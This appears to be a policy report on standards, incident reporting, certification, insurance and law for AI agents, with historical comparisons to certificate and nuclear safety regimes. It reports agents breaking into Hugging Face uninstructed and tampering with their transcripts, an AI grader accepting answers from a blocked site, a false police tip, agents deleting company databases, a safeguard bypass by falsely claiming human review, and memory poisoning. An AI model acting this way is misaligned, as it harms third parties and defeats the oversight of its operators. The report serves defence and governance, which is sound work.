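The Frontier Model Forum's brief of 3 June 2026 is organised by layer, covering the model, the controls around it, the harness and the tools. It describes what some developers already do, such as offering a "logged out" mode in which the agent can browse without the user's credentials. Others connect outside tools through a vetted directory, or stop the agent from automatically opening unfamiliar web addresses, since an attacker can hide stolen data in an address. For the harness, the brief emphasises memory poisoning, where an attacker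 plants false information in an agent's saved notes and the agent keeps acting on it long after the source is gone.

The brief sets no thresholds. It recommends sandboxing but doesn't specify how strong the sandbox should be or whether it should be on by default, so Claude Code's optional sandbox fits the advice as well as a mandatory one would. AI companies support the Forum, so it may struggle to publish a limit that one of them would fail.

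Governments have published advice for companies that use agents. On 1 May 2026, the US and four allied countries issued *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which has 30 pages and more than 100 recommendations, according to Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*. A small business would probably struggle to work through them all. The agencies advise organisations to start with clearly defined, low-risk tasks and extend an agent's role gradually. Their recommendations cover an agent's whole life, from design and outside components to daily operation, according to *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026). The agencies paid particular attention to critical infrastructure and defence.

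Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework asks companies to limit an agent's tools and data before deploying it, and to name the people responsible for the agent. It also asks them to decide when a person must approve an action, and to check that this approval remains effective. Few other documents address so directly the risk that the person approving actions stops paying attention.

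China's national *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from September 2025, covers AI in general and lists preventing loss of control among its principles. In March 2026, China's industry ministry issued more specific guidance for users of OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant earlier called Moltbot. It advised them to install official versions, limit the assistant's exposure to the internet and give it only the permissions it needed.

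### NIST's wider programme

NIST started its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes its three areas of work: industry-led standards, open protocols, and research into security and identity. NIST (2026) said its research would include security evaluations to inform protocol development and "consumer comparison". Buyers can't see which agent is safer, and these evaluations could help if NIST published results for named products.

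So far the programme has mostly gathered information and produced guidance. NIST asked industry for comments on agent security, with a March deadline, and announced April listening sessions with the finance, health care and education sectors (Pillsbury, 2026). More than 400 people attended a workshop on AI incidents on 14 May. The identity tenets and a set of practices for incidents followed in October.

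In August 2025 NIST also proposed a more exacting project, "control overlays", which adapt its catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI, with separate overlays for single agents and groups of agents. An overlay sets out which controls an organisation should apply and how, so an assessor would have specific controls to check.

ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that workshop participants wanted companies to contain an agent by cancelling its permissions, because disconnecting one computer may not stop an agent with access to several online services. They also said investigators may not be able to reproduce an incident, because a model can respond differently to the same input. Good records from the time of the incident therefore matter more than they do for ordinary software. NIST plans to update its main incident response guide,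 and the new version could cover harm from malfunctions as well as attacks.

### SAFE, an industry scheme for reporting incidents

The Open Secure AI Alliance formed on 27 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. On 4 August it published a draft of the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face led the drafting. The Linux Foundation hosts the request for comments. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined by 4 August, though each had already had an incident caused by its agents or would soon disclose one.

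Members would report any case in which an AI system enters or exploits an outside system without authorisation or breaches confidential information. They would also report a case in which an agent keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it shouldn't be there, as well as some near misses. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* gives the proposed timetable:

1. The member notifies the affected organisations as soon as possible.
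2. It sends SAFE a confidential first report within four business days.
3. Where appropriate, it publishes a preliminary factual report within 30 days.
4. It provides an update on repairs within 90 days.

OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July. If the deadlines run from the day a company makes that link, the first report would have been due on 24 July, the public one by 19 August and the update by 18 October. But its agents had been getting online without permission since May, and the deadlines would not have led to reports of those earlier escapes unless OpenAI had recognised them as reportable.

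Members would also preserve prompts, tool calls, permissions and credentials. An Nvidia executive compared the harness to a flight recorder, because it can monitor everything the agent does. The comparison holds only if the agent can't tamper with the record. In the Hugging Face case, some agents tampered with their transcripts.

Under the draft, a company can't avoid reporting by explaining that the agent thought it was in a simulation: "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." The reporting triggers also don't depend on whether an attacker planted the agent's instructions, so SAFE could cover an attack on a commercial product as well as a failed test. The alliance says it has met little resistance, although the draft gives no legal protection to companies that report.

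### The ten practices, step by step

On 16 October NIST, the NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). Allied guidance had come out five months earlier, in May, although the National Law Review calls the October document the first government effort to advise designers and deployers on the risks of agents. Unlike the May guidance, the October document is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. CISA especially had in mind "pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards" (quoted in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*).

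The agencies ask those organisations to do the following:

1. **Build technical controls.** Give agents only the access they need, use infrastructure once and then discard it, and restrict network traffic to a short list of addresses where possible. Look for ways an agent could copy its model's weights or run the model unmonitored. Expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the setup frequently.
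2. **Prepare people.** Agree how to score an incident's severity, run drills, and open a channel for reports from outsiders. Start or resume a run only when senior leaders accept the risk.
3. **Watch for unexpected activity.** Monitor the model, the harness, the host computer and the network. Place "canaries", which are decoys that raise an alarm if an agent reaches them.
4. **Protect the monitors.** Keep logs out of the agents' reach and try to defeat the monitors in tests. Treat the output that a monitor reads as a possible attack on the monitor itself.
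5. **Preserve evidence.** Keep the model weights, the logs and even the tool calls that the system rejected. Have people verify the key facts, and cross-check them with a model from a different family.
6. **Shut the activity down.** Stop the affected runs automatically and pause similar agents. Cancel any credentials they obtained, and remove back doors and hidden communication channels.
7. **Verify containment before restarting.** Rebuild from clean copies, and check that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. If it happened in training, make sure the recovery doesn't reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect.
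8. **Tell the affected parties.** Include organisations whose systems the agent only passed through, and share timelines and transcripts with their investigators.
9. **Notify government.** Meet any legal duties, then voluntarily report control incidents and near misses to CAISSI and the NSA.
10. **Inform the public.** Share details where appropriate, as early as feasible.

Several of these practices address failures that had already happened at AI companies. An AI agent at Anthropic overlooked the transcripts of a fourth break-in, which is a reason to cross-check an AI investigator's work. At OpenAI, a model that graded other models' work accepted some answers obtained from a blocked government website. Practice 7 is meant to keep training from rewarding that kind of behavior. OpenAI's staff also let a run continue in June after an alert about it. Under practice 6, the company would already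 have had a shutdown policy when the alert came.

ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* says a group of outside experts on containing agents, part of a NIST-run consortium, commented on the draft. Some of the advice is specific enough to test. For example, an auditor could ask a laboratory to replay an old incident and see whether the new controls stop it. Other parts, such as the advice to share information "where appropriate", let the company decide.

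### Why prompt injection is excluded

The agencies count only "uninstructed" actions as control incidents, meaning actions that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take. The theft of the shop's key would therefore be an ordinary cybersecurity incident, covered by existing rules, because the agent followed a planted instruction. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face without being told to, so that was a control incident.

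A laboratory needs to find the attacker if its agent was tricked, but may need to change how it trains the model if the agent acted on its own.

But a company may not know the cause at first. It would have to search everything the agent had read to rule out a planted instruction, so it needs to start collecting evidence before it knows which category applies. The definition also leaves unclear whether another agent can be an "adversarial source". Some agents in the Hugging Face case may have joined the attack because other agents had written to them. It would be odd to count those agents' actions as instructed but not the first agent's.

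Parnes objects that the exclusion leaves a blind spot for companies that use agents. He also notes that the four monitored layers don't include identity. An agent in a business system acts through access tokens and service accounts, so the best evidence may be in a log kept by the system it reached, which the agent didn't write. He advises potential victims to keep those logs long enough to investigate an incident. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and nobody noticed for 72 days. Google took about four months to confirm a breach from May, so a victim that deleted its logs after 90 days might have had nothing left to examine.

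Parnes sells security services to such companies, but his point about identity is sound, and NIST's own identity tenets came out 11 days after the ten practices. His complaint that the practices ignore victims is only partly fair. Under practice 8, laboratories should notify victims, and practice 2 includes a channel for hearing from them, but the document contains no guidance on what victims themselves should do.

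### CISA's advice on attacks by agents

CISA issued a different kind of guidance on 30 November, about criminals and state-backed groups that use agents to break into networks. It named several tools, including ARTEX, which was involved in the WorkOS case. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* quotes the agency as saying that these tools change the speed and scale of attacks but not the methods.

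The advice is therefore mostly familiar: reduce internet exposure, patch serious flaws first, apply least privilege and divide the network into separate parts. The newer advice is to respond faster. Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, reports that CISA wants organisations to authorise containment in advance. According to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), the researcher Florian Roth warns that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a system offline still takes an hour.

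Ireland's cybersecurity centre also suggests setting decoys, because agents that favour speed over stealth are likely to touch them. Practice 3 uses decoys to catch an agent that has escaped from a test. CISA's guidance helps companies that run agents, because an attacker's agent could steal the credentials that a legitimate agent uses, but it isn't a standard for agent products.

### The formal standards bodies

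ISO and IEC, the main international standards bodies, publish ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI within an organisation. An auditor can check whether the organisation assesses risks and assigns responsibilities, but the audit doesn't involve attacking an agent to see whether it reveals a password. The Frontier Model Forum notes that ISO/IEC 27001, the older standard for information security, still applies to the servers and accounts around an agent.

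ETSI, a European standards body, published EN 304 223 in early 2026. It sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, grouped under 13 principles that run from design to retirement. The threats it covers include indirect prompt injection. Because the standard is written for AI systems in general, companies have to work out for themselves how its requirements apply to an agent that can run commands.

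CEN and CENELEC, which write many of Europe's product standards, are jointly developing standards to support the EU's AI Act, including one on cybersecurity. The Act sorts systems mainly by use, so these standards would apply to an agent that screens job applicants but not necessarily to one that edits code.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has the most direct influence on agents, because OAuth, DPoP and Rich Authorization Requests are all IETF standards. Its WIMSE working group is also standardising how programs identify themselves across systems, and @IT lists this work among the tools NIST is considering for agents. The IETF has also received many proposals specifically about agents. Anyone can submit one, and posting it gives it no official standing, so a vendor that says it follows an "IETF draft" may be following a document nobody else has adopted.

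### How the documents compare

The table separates requirements that a tester could check from advice that depends on judgement.

| Document | Main audience | Can a requirement be tested? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP and A2A specifications | Developers of agents and tools | Yes, such as refusing a token meant for another service | Developers test their own software |
| NIST's identity tenets | Organisations that deploy agents, and standards bodies | In part: a tester can check that a credential expires, but not easily that access is minimal | No outside checker |
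| OWASP's list | Developers and security teams | Mostly not | No outside checker |
| Frontier Model Forum's brief | Developers, deployers and users | No | No outside checker |
| Allied guidance of May 2026 | Organisations adopting agents, especially in infrastructure and defence | Some recommendations | Each organisation assesses itself |
| Singapore's framework | Companies deploying agents | Mostly not | Each company assesses itself |
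| SAFE draft | Alliance members | Yes, the deadlines, if the date of discovery is known | Members report on themselves |
| Ten practices | Organisations training or testing agents | Some, such as replaying an incident | Outside auditors, if the organisation hires them |

The documents agree on many points. Nearly all of them call for least privilege, and most recommend keeping records of what agents do. NIST, the Coalition for Secure AI and Kantara all treat agents as needing their own identities. The Frontier Model Forum recommends sandboxes, and the ten practices include isolation in training and testing. Following all these recommendations would probably have prevented or limited most of the incidents on record, including the one in which Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database.

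They agree less about human approval. The allied agencies call human oversight an essential prerequisite. The Frontier Model Forum recommends confirmation for high-stakes actions but worries that some approval prompts create only an illusion of oversight. NIST goes further in its August post, warning that frequent prompts could weaken accountability because people approve them by reflex. As @IT explains, NIST points to an alternative in which a person approves a "flight plan" beforehand and the system stops the agent if it departs from the plan. This resembles CapScope's ceiling on permissions and has the same difficulty with jobs whose steps nobody can predict.

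### The missing numbers

None of these documents sets a limit on how often prompt injections may succeed before a product is unfit to sell. Such a limit would mean little unless the standard also specified how many attempts the attacker gets, what the attacker knows, and which harmful actions count. For example, the screen-operating agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 would pass a 20% limit if the attacker had one attempt but fail it badly if the attacker had 200. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that many agent security issues have no standard benchmark.

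A strict limit on successful attacks would require a lot of testing. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one attack in 1,000 succeeds, a tester would have to make about 3,000 independent attempts and see all of them fail. A new version of the model could require another 3,000, and Claude Code and its rivals change every week. The result would still cover only the kinds of attack tested.

Deterministic controls are much easier to write into a standard. A tester can put a fake key on the machine and check whether the agent's commands can read it or reach a forbidden address. It would also make sense to set the limit on the injection rate according to what the agent can do. A 1% rate may be tolerable for an agent in a sandbox with no secrets, but not for one that can pay any recipient. For an agent that can make payments, a standard could require ordinary code to block those to new recipients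 until a person approves them, so the injection rate would matter less.

The documents also don't specify how much usefulness a company should give up for security, although CaMeL's test results show that the loss can be large. They don't set a deadline for repairing a flaw in an agent that customers are already using, either. SAFE's draft comes closest, with an update on repairs after 90 days, but a company could meet that deadline by reporting that the repairs are unfinished.

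## What makes a company follow a voluntary standard?

A company that ignores OWASP's list or NIST's identity tenets breaks no law. It may follow them anyway if it would otherwise lose customers, insurance or goodwill in government. By the end of 2026, some companies were paying for outside tests of their agents to win business customers, while insurers were still working out how to price the risk. AI companies had kept their public pledges unevenly. The European laws that cover agent products most directly don't fully apply until the end of 2027.

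### What business customers ask for

Before a large business buys software, its security team usually sends the vendor a questionnaire and asks for certificates showing that it meets security standards. A vendor that can't supply them may lose the sale or wait months for approval, so a standard can spread even if no law requires it. Schellman (2026), an auditing firm that sells such certificates, says purchases of agents are slowing because each buyer does its own risk assessment.

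The usual certificates cover the vendor's organisation. For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines how a company controls things like staff access to its servers, and for a "Type 2" report it also checks that the controls worked over several months. ISO/IEC 27001, for information security, and ISO/IEC 42001, for AI, likewise examine how the company is run and don't require anyone to test its agents by attacking them. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* confirms that SOC 2 leaves out agent-specific risks. The makers of workflow agents, who tend to treat safety as a matter of certificates, may therefore satisfy a buyer's questionnaire even if nobody outside the company has tested their agent this way.

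Some vendors now buy an additional certificate for the agent itself. Fieldguide (2026), which sells agents to accounting firms, already had a SOC 2 report and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate when it added AIUC-1 in May. It said the new certificate would show customers that its agents met the standards set by security, legal and procurement teams.

Buyers seem to have some influence, but there is little good evidence of how much. The company behind the AIUC-1 standard claims that over 95% of corporate AI pilots never reach deployment and that legal and security concerns are among the main barriers. It gives no sample or source for the figure, and it sells the remedy it proposes. Zeltser, a security executive, writes that demand from buyers would be the clearest reason for a vendor to get the certificate, but doesn't show that buyers demand it.

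### AIUC-1 and who pays the auditor

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched AIUC-1 in 2025. The standard has more than 50 controls, and certification works roughly as follows:

1. The vendor decides which agent, tools and data the certificate will cover. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent".
2. AIUC helps the vendor fix gaps in its policies and technical safeguards.
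3. AIUC tests the agent against thousands of hostile scenarios, including prompt injections, data leaks and unsafe tool calls.
4. An auditor chosen by the vendor examines the evidence, such as code, settings and logs.
5. AIUC issues the certificate. It repeats the technical tests every quarter, and the vendor has a new audit each year.

This certificate, unlike the older ones, requires someone to attack the agent. But the tests are quarterly, which is a long gap for a product that changes every week, and a vendor can certify one narrow agent while selling several. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which agent, tools and model versions the audit covered, and to look at the latest quarterly results.

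The larger problem is financial conflicts of interest. The vendor pays an auditor that wants to be hired again. AIUC writes the standard, helps vendors meet it, tests the result, issues the certificate, sells insurance to vendors that pass, and accredits the auditors. The accounting firm Sensiba gained full accreditation in November after AIUC watched it audit a customer service company (Sensiba, 2026). Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them.

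AIUC's founders reply that lax certification would hurt AIUC itself, because it would lose money when certified agents cause losses. The strength of that incentive depends on how much of the risk AIUC keeps. When it announced the first policy, AIUC said "leading insurers" provided the cover. If those insurers bear most of the losses, AIUC has less financial reason to certify strictly.

Established bodies have started to work with AIUC. BSI, the British certification company, now offers the AIUC certificate (BSI, *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). In October 2026 the AICPA, the American accountants' body that governs SOC 2, announced a joint certification with AIUC (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). An older professional body could bring stricter rules on auditors' independence, but vendors would still pay for their own certification, as they do for SOC 2 reports.

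### Insurers

An insurer can reward safeguards with lower premiums. AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurance for agents could work like car insurance, which costs less for cars with airbags and anti-lock brakes. He presented insurance as an alternative to regulation, which he called "hard to get right", and to voluntary safety commitments, which companies were already abandoning.

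The first insurance policy tied to AIUC-1 came in February 2026 and covered voice agents made by ElevenLabs. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) says that the agents first went through more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures. The policy covers losses such as those caused by an agent giving a customer wrong information. This is an example of safeguards and insurance going together, but it doesn't show that ElevenLabs made its agents safer to get the cover.

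Most businesses still depend on insurance policies written for other risks. In April 2026, a Cursor agent wiped the data of a company called PocketOS, which also lost its backups and was left with a three-month-old copy. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) uses the case to show why cyber insurance might not pay. Cyber policies usually assume that someone broke in, but this agent used a valid token that had too many permissions.

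The position differs by type of policy:

| Type of insurance | What insurers are doing about AI |
|---|---|
| General liability | Since January 2026, a standard US form has let them exclude harm caused by generative AI |
| Directors' and professional liability | Some have sought to exclude every claim that involves AI |
| Cyber | Most are clarifying that existing cover includes AI, sometimes with a low limit |
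| Policies written for AI | A few insurers sell them, and more are coming |

Most large insurers have adopted the general liability exclusion or a broader one, according to Artzt and deVadoss in *Agentic AI and the law*. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* found from interviews with executives and analysts that cyber insurers have been more accommodating. But their cover may be limited. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a customer with $5 million of cyber cover who could claim only $500,000 for a loss involving AI.

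A policy from the insurer Cowbell comes closer to the PocketOS case. From 1 January 2027, it will cover small and medium-sized American businesses when an agent exceeds its authority or acts without a required approval, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*.

Insurers have few past claims to help them set prices, and many customers may have losses from agents at the same time. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1% chance a year of losing $100,000. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will rarely see more than 130, so it needs about $13 million in a bad year. If all 10,000 use the same AI model and the 1% is the chance of a fault that hits all of them, the insurer usually pays nothing but occasionally owes $1 billion. The average loss per business is $1,000 a year in both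 cases. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a single loss of $400 million, but not 10,000 claims from one AI provider's error.

Insurers could still influence agents through the questions they ask. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* recommends that they ask who is accountable for each autonomous system and what stops it from reaching data outside its task. PYMNTS's *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI's Hidden Ceiling?* suggests that cover and premiums may come to depend on permission controls, human approval and monitoring. Until insurers have more claims data, they can't know how much to discount premiums for companies that sandbox their agents.

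### Pledges to the White House in 2023

Fifteen AI companies made eight commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them a year later. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the companies promised to have insiders and outsiders test their models by attacking them, to reward people who report flaws, and to protect model weights. The tests were to consider how a model uses tools. But the commitments applied only to models more powerful than the company's current best, so they didn't cover a new agent built on an existing model.

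*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored the 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions drawn from the commitments, based on what each had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, while Apple scored 13%.

Companies did badly on two commitments that matter for security. They averaged 34% on rewarding outside reports of flaws, and eight of them scored zero. On protecting model weights, 11 scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but that is impossible, because none of the other five companies scored above 66.7%.)

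A score of zero means the researchers found no public evidence of compliance, and a company may have good reasons to keep the details of its security private. High scores are also hard to interpret. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but such reports also advertise the models. Many companies met the commitment on labelling AI-made images and audio only because they didn't make any. Wang, Huang and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had changed their behaviour because of the pledge. They recommend that future commitments specify what counts as compliance and require companies to publish evidence of it.

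### Testing agreements and the cyber-defence letter

The agreements between AI companies and CAISI involve actual tests, at least some of which have led to fixes. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI examine their models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports more than 40 completed assessments. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that earlier tests found ways around Anthropic's safeguards, such as falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, and that Anthropic fixed these weaknesses.

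By agreeing, companies get to help define what the government regards as safe, and they might hope to avoid stricter rules. The day before the announcement, The New York Times reported that the administration was considering mandatory reviews. In June the president instead ordered a voluntary review scheme, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The timing fits the idea that the threat of a law encourages companies to volunteer, but negotiations with five companies must have started before the Times report.

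CAISI focuses on national security risks in models, so a good result in its evaluations is weak evidence that a finished agent keeps credentials secure. CAISI also has no permanent basis in law, so a later administration could end the programme.

On 27 August nearly 130 organisations, led by OpenAI, signed an open letter on cyber defence. They were mainly worried about attackers who use AI, although Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) connects the letter to the break-in at Hugging Face. The signatories asked every organisation to fix its most dangerous weaknesses first, and asked AI companies to make their systems' actions traceable. OpenAI also made three commitments of its own, including subsidised access to its security models for public bodies and nonprofits. SecurityWeek's *Tech, Cybersecurity Giants Unite Behind OpenAI-Led Cyber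 Defense Pledge* gives no number or deadline for any of these promises. Without targets, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a signatory has kept its promises.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence resembles the 2023 pledges but adds outside audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported on the signing of 29 September. The six companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The document is one page long and has four layers:

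1. Internal controls monitor models during training and use, and keep them from hacking or otherwise gaining unintended access to systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of reports and sees that the company acts on them.

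The first layer covers the kind of failure that led to the Hugging Face break-in. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't specify a common auditor or testing method. One company's auditor might try to break out of the sandbox while another's only reads the sandbox policy, and both companies could report a successful audit.

The companies met US administration officials on 3 December, nine weeks after signing the AI accord, and set the first deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines.

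| Deadline | What the companies said they would do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance |

These are more precise than anything in the 2023 commitments, and the public should be able to see whether a company announces its process on time. The order is odd, though, because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards to audit against. According to TNOnline's *EUA* (2026), the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum and have acknowledged that they need auditing standards.

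### Which laws reach agents

Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* judged in October 2026 that competing AI bills in the US Congress were unlikely to advance soon. California and New York have laws for the developers of the most capable models, and the European Union has three laws that can apply to agent products.

| Law | What it can reach | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Agents in listed uses, such as screening job applicants, and AI in regulated products | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
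| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Software sold in the EU | 11 September 2026 for reporting, 11 December 2027 for most other duties |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Defective products, including software | Products put on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most capable models | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the most capable models | 1 January 2027 |

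A law that took effect in July 2026 delayed the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). The Act classifies systems mainly by use, so a coding agent would normally fall outside these rules, however much access it has.

The Cyber Resilience Act fits coding agents better because it covers ordinary software. Makers must already report actively exploited flaws within 24 hours of learning about them. From December 2027 they must also sell products with secure default settings and provide security updates. A regulator could then ask whether a coding agent with an optional sandbox is secure by default, a question that no voluntary standard for agents has settled. The law less clearly covers a workflow agent that runs entirely on its maker's servers, because it applies to online services mainly when a product needs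 them to function.

The Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. It covers destroyed data, but only for individuals who didn't use the data for work. Someone whose agent deletes the family photos might have a claim, but a company in PocketOS's position would not.

The California and New York laws focus on catastrophic risks. Developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. A deleted database or a stolen key would rarely be serious enough to count as a critical incident.

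### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

A legislature can leave the technical details of a law to a standard. Under the EU AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, a company that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. It may use another method, but then it has to show that the method meets those requirements, which is much harder than following the standard.

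California uses companies' own documents in a similar way. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining, among other things, how they draw on national and international standards, and then to follow that framework. A developer that wrote the ten practices into its framework could be penalised for ignoring them, even though NIST, the NSA and CISA published them as advice.

A contract can make a voluntary standard binding between a vendor and a single customer. If a bank's contract requires the vendor to keep its AIUC-1 certificate, a vendor that loses the certificate has broken the contract. An insurer may refuse a claim if the customer said its agents ran in a sandbox and they didn't. In a negligence case, a court can treat a widely used standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done, which could matter in the states' lawsuits against OpenAI.

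Public promises also carry some legal risk. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive customers, including by claiming security measures they don't have. In September 2026 an FTC official confirmed an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, as Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. This risk also gives companies a reason to promise nothing specific, because they are then harder to accuse of breaking their word.

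Two California bills dealt with who should check AI systems. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let approved private bodies certify them and given certified developers a defence in some injury lawsuits. That defence would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but it would also have made it harder for victims to win compensation when a certifier had been lax. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and let the public report their misconduct, which would have addressed part of the problem with AIUC-1.

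### The case against compulsion

Compulsory standards cost small companies a larger share of their revenue. A $100,000 audit takes 10% of the revenue of a company that earns $1 million a year, and 0.001% of the revenue of one that earns $10 billion. Large companies can also spare staff to sit on the committees that write the standards. In the study of the 2023 pledges, the six companies with the highest scores were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are among the largest technology and AI companies. Part of their lead may come from having more people to write and publish documents, and a law that rewarded companies for publishing documents would favour them too.

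Compliance can also become box-ticking. Diana Kelley, a security executive quoted by SecureWorld, warned that government reviews must not become "a bottleneck or a checkbox exercise". A legal requirement can make this worse, because companies that want only the certificate will look for the least demanding auditor. Zeltser reports that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already hurt the credibility of SOC 2, even though no general law requires it.

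A law may also preserve a bad idea. If a legislature had written rules for coding agents in early 2025, it might well have required a person to approve every command, since Claude Code worked that way. Once approval fatigue set in, companies would have had to keep a weak safeguard or ask the legislature to change the law. Wang, Huang and colleagues criticize the 2023 pledges but credit voluntary measures with letting companies try different approaches.

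These objections are weaker against a few narrow duties than against a full set of rules. Checking that an agent can't read a fake key left outside its sandbox costs little, even for a small company, and the company can still choose how to build the sandbox. Lawmakers can also adjust penalties to a company's size. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, small companies must report exploited flaws like everyone else but don't face fines for missing the 24-hour deadline.

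## Did other industries set safety and security standards before or after serious harm?

Website certificates, payment cards, connected home devices and nuclear power all got their main security or safety standards after serious harm. Cryptographers and biologists wrote theirs before serious harm occurred. The order is often less clear than it looks from the dates, because people may spend years drafting a standard before an accident, and it may take years more before anyone faces consequences for ignoring it.

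| Case | Harm that came first | Who wrote the standard | What made it bind | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website certificates | Forged certificates from the Dutch issuer DigiNotar, 2011 | Certificate issuers and browser makers | Browsers can reject an issuer's certificates | About a year from the break-in to the effective date |
| Payment cards | Thefts of card numbers from online shops, from about 2000 | The card networks | Contracts with banks and merchants | About 5 years |
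| Consumer devices | The Mirai attacks, 2016 | The UK government, then ETSI | UK law | Under 4 years to the European standard, 7½ to the law |
| Nuclear operators | The Three Mile Island accident, 1979 | The utilities | Pressure from other utilities, backed by an insurer and a regulator | 9 months to found an institute, 9 years to prove its power |
| Encryption against quantum computers | None known | NIST, with cryptographers from many countries | Federal rules, for US agencies | Nearly 8 years from the call for designs |
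| Recombinant DNA | None known | Biologists, then the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) | Loss of NIH grants | 2 years from the call for a pause |

### Website certificates

A certificate is a file that lets a browser confirm that it has reached the real website and not an impostor's. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates. In 2011 browsers accepted certificates from about 600 authorities, and any of them could issue one for any site. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, concludes that the system was only as secure as its weakest authority.

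That year the weakest was probably DigiNotar. Prins (2011), in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*, reported what his security company, Fox-IT, found there:

1. Intruders left their first traces in DigiNotar's network on 17 June.
2. On 10 July they created a certificate for Google's websites.
3. On 19 July DigiNotar found 128 forged certificates in a routine check. It revoked them, and more in the following days, but missed the Google one.
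4. From 4 August the Google certificate was in heavy use. About 300,000 internet addresses, over 99% of them in Iran, connected to what looked like Google, so someone could have read their users' email.
5. Google's Chrome browser warned an Iranian user, who posted about it. The case became public on 29 August, and DigiNotar revoked the certificate that evening.

Heavy use of the forged certificates began 16 days after DigiNotar first knew of forgeries, and ENISA blames the company for not telling customers or the government immediately. Fox-IT counted 531 forged certificates, but DigiNotar had no complete record of them, so browser makers stopped accepting any certificate it had issued. The company went bankrupt within weeks.

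DigiNotar was breached even though an ETSI standard for certificate authorities already existed and the company had passed an independent audit against it every year. Fox-IT found a weak administrator password, unpatched software and no antivirus protection on the servers it examined.

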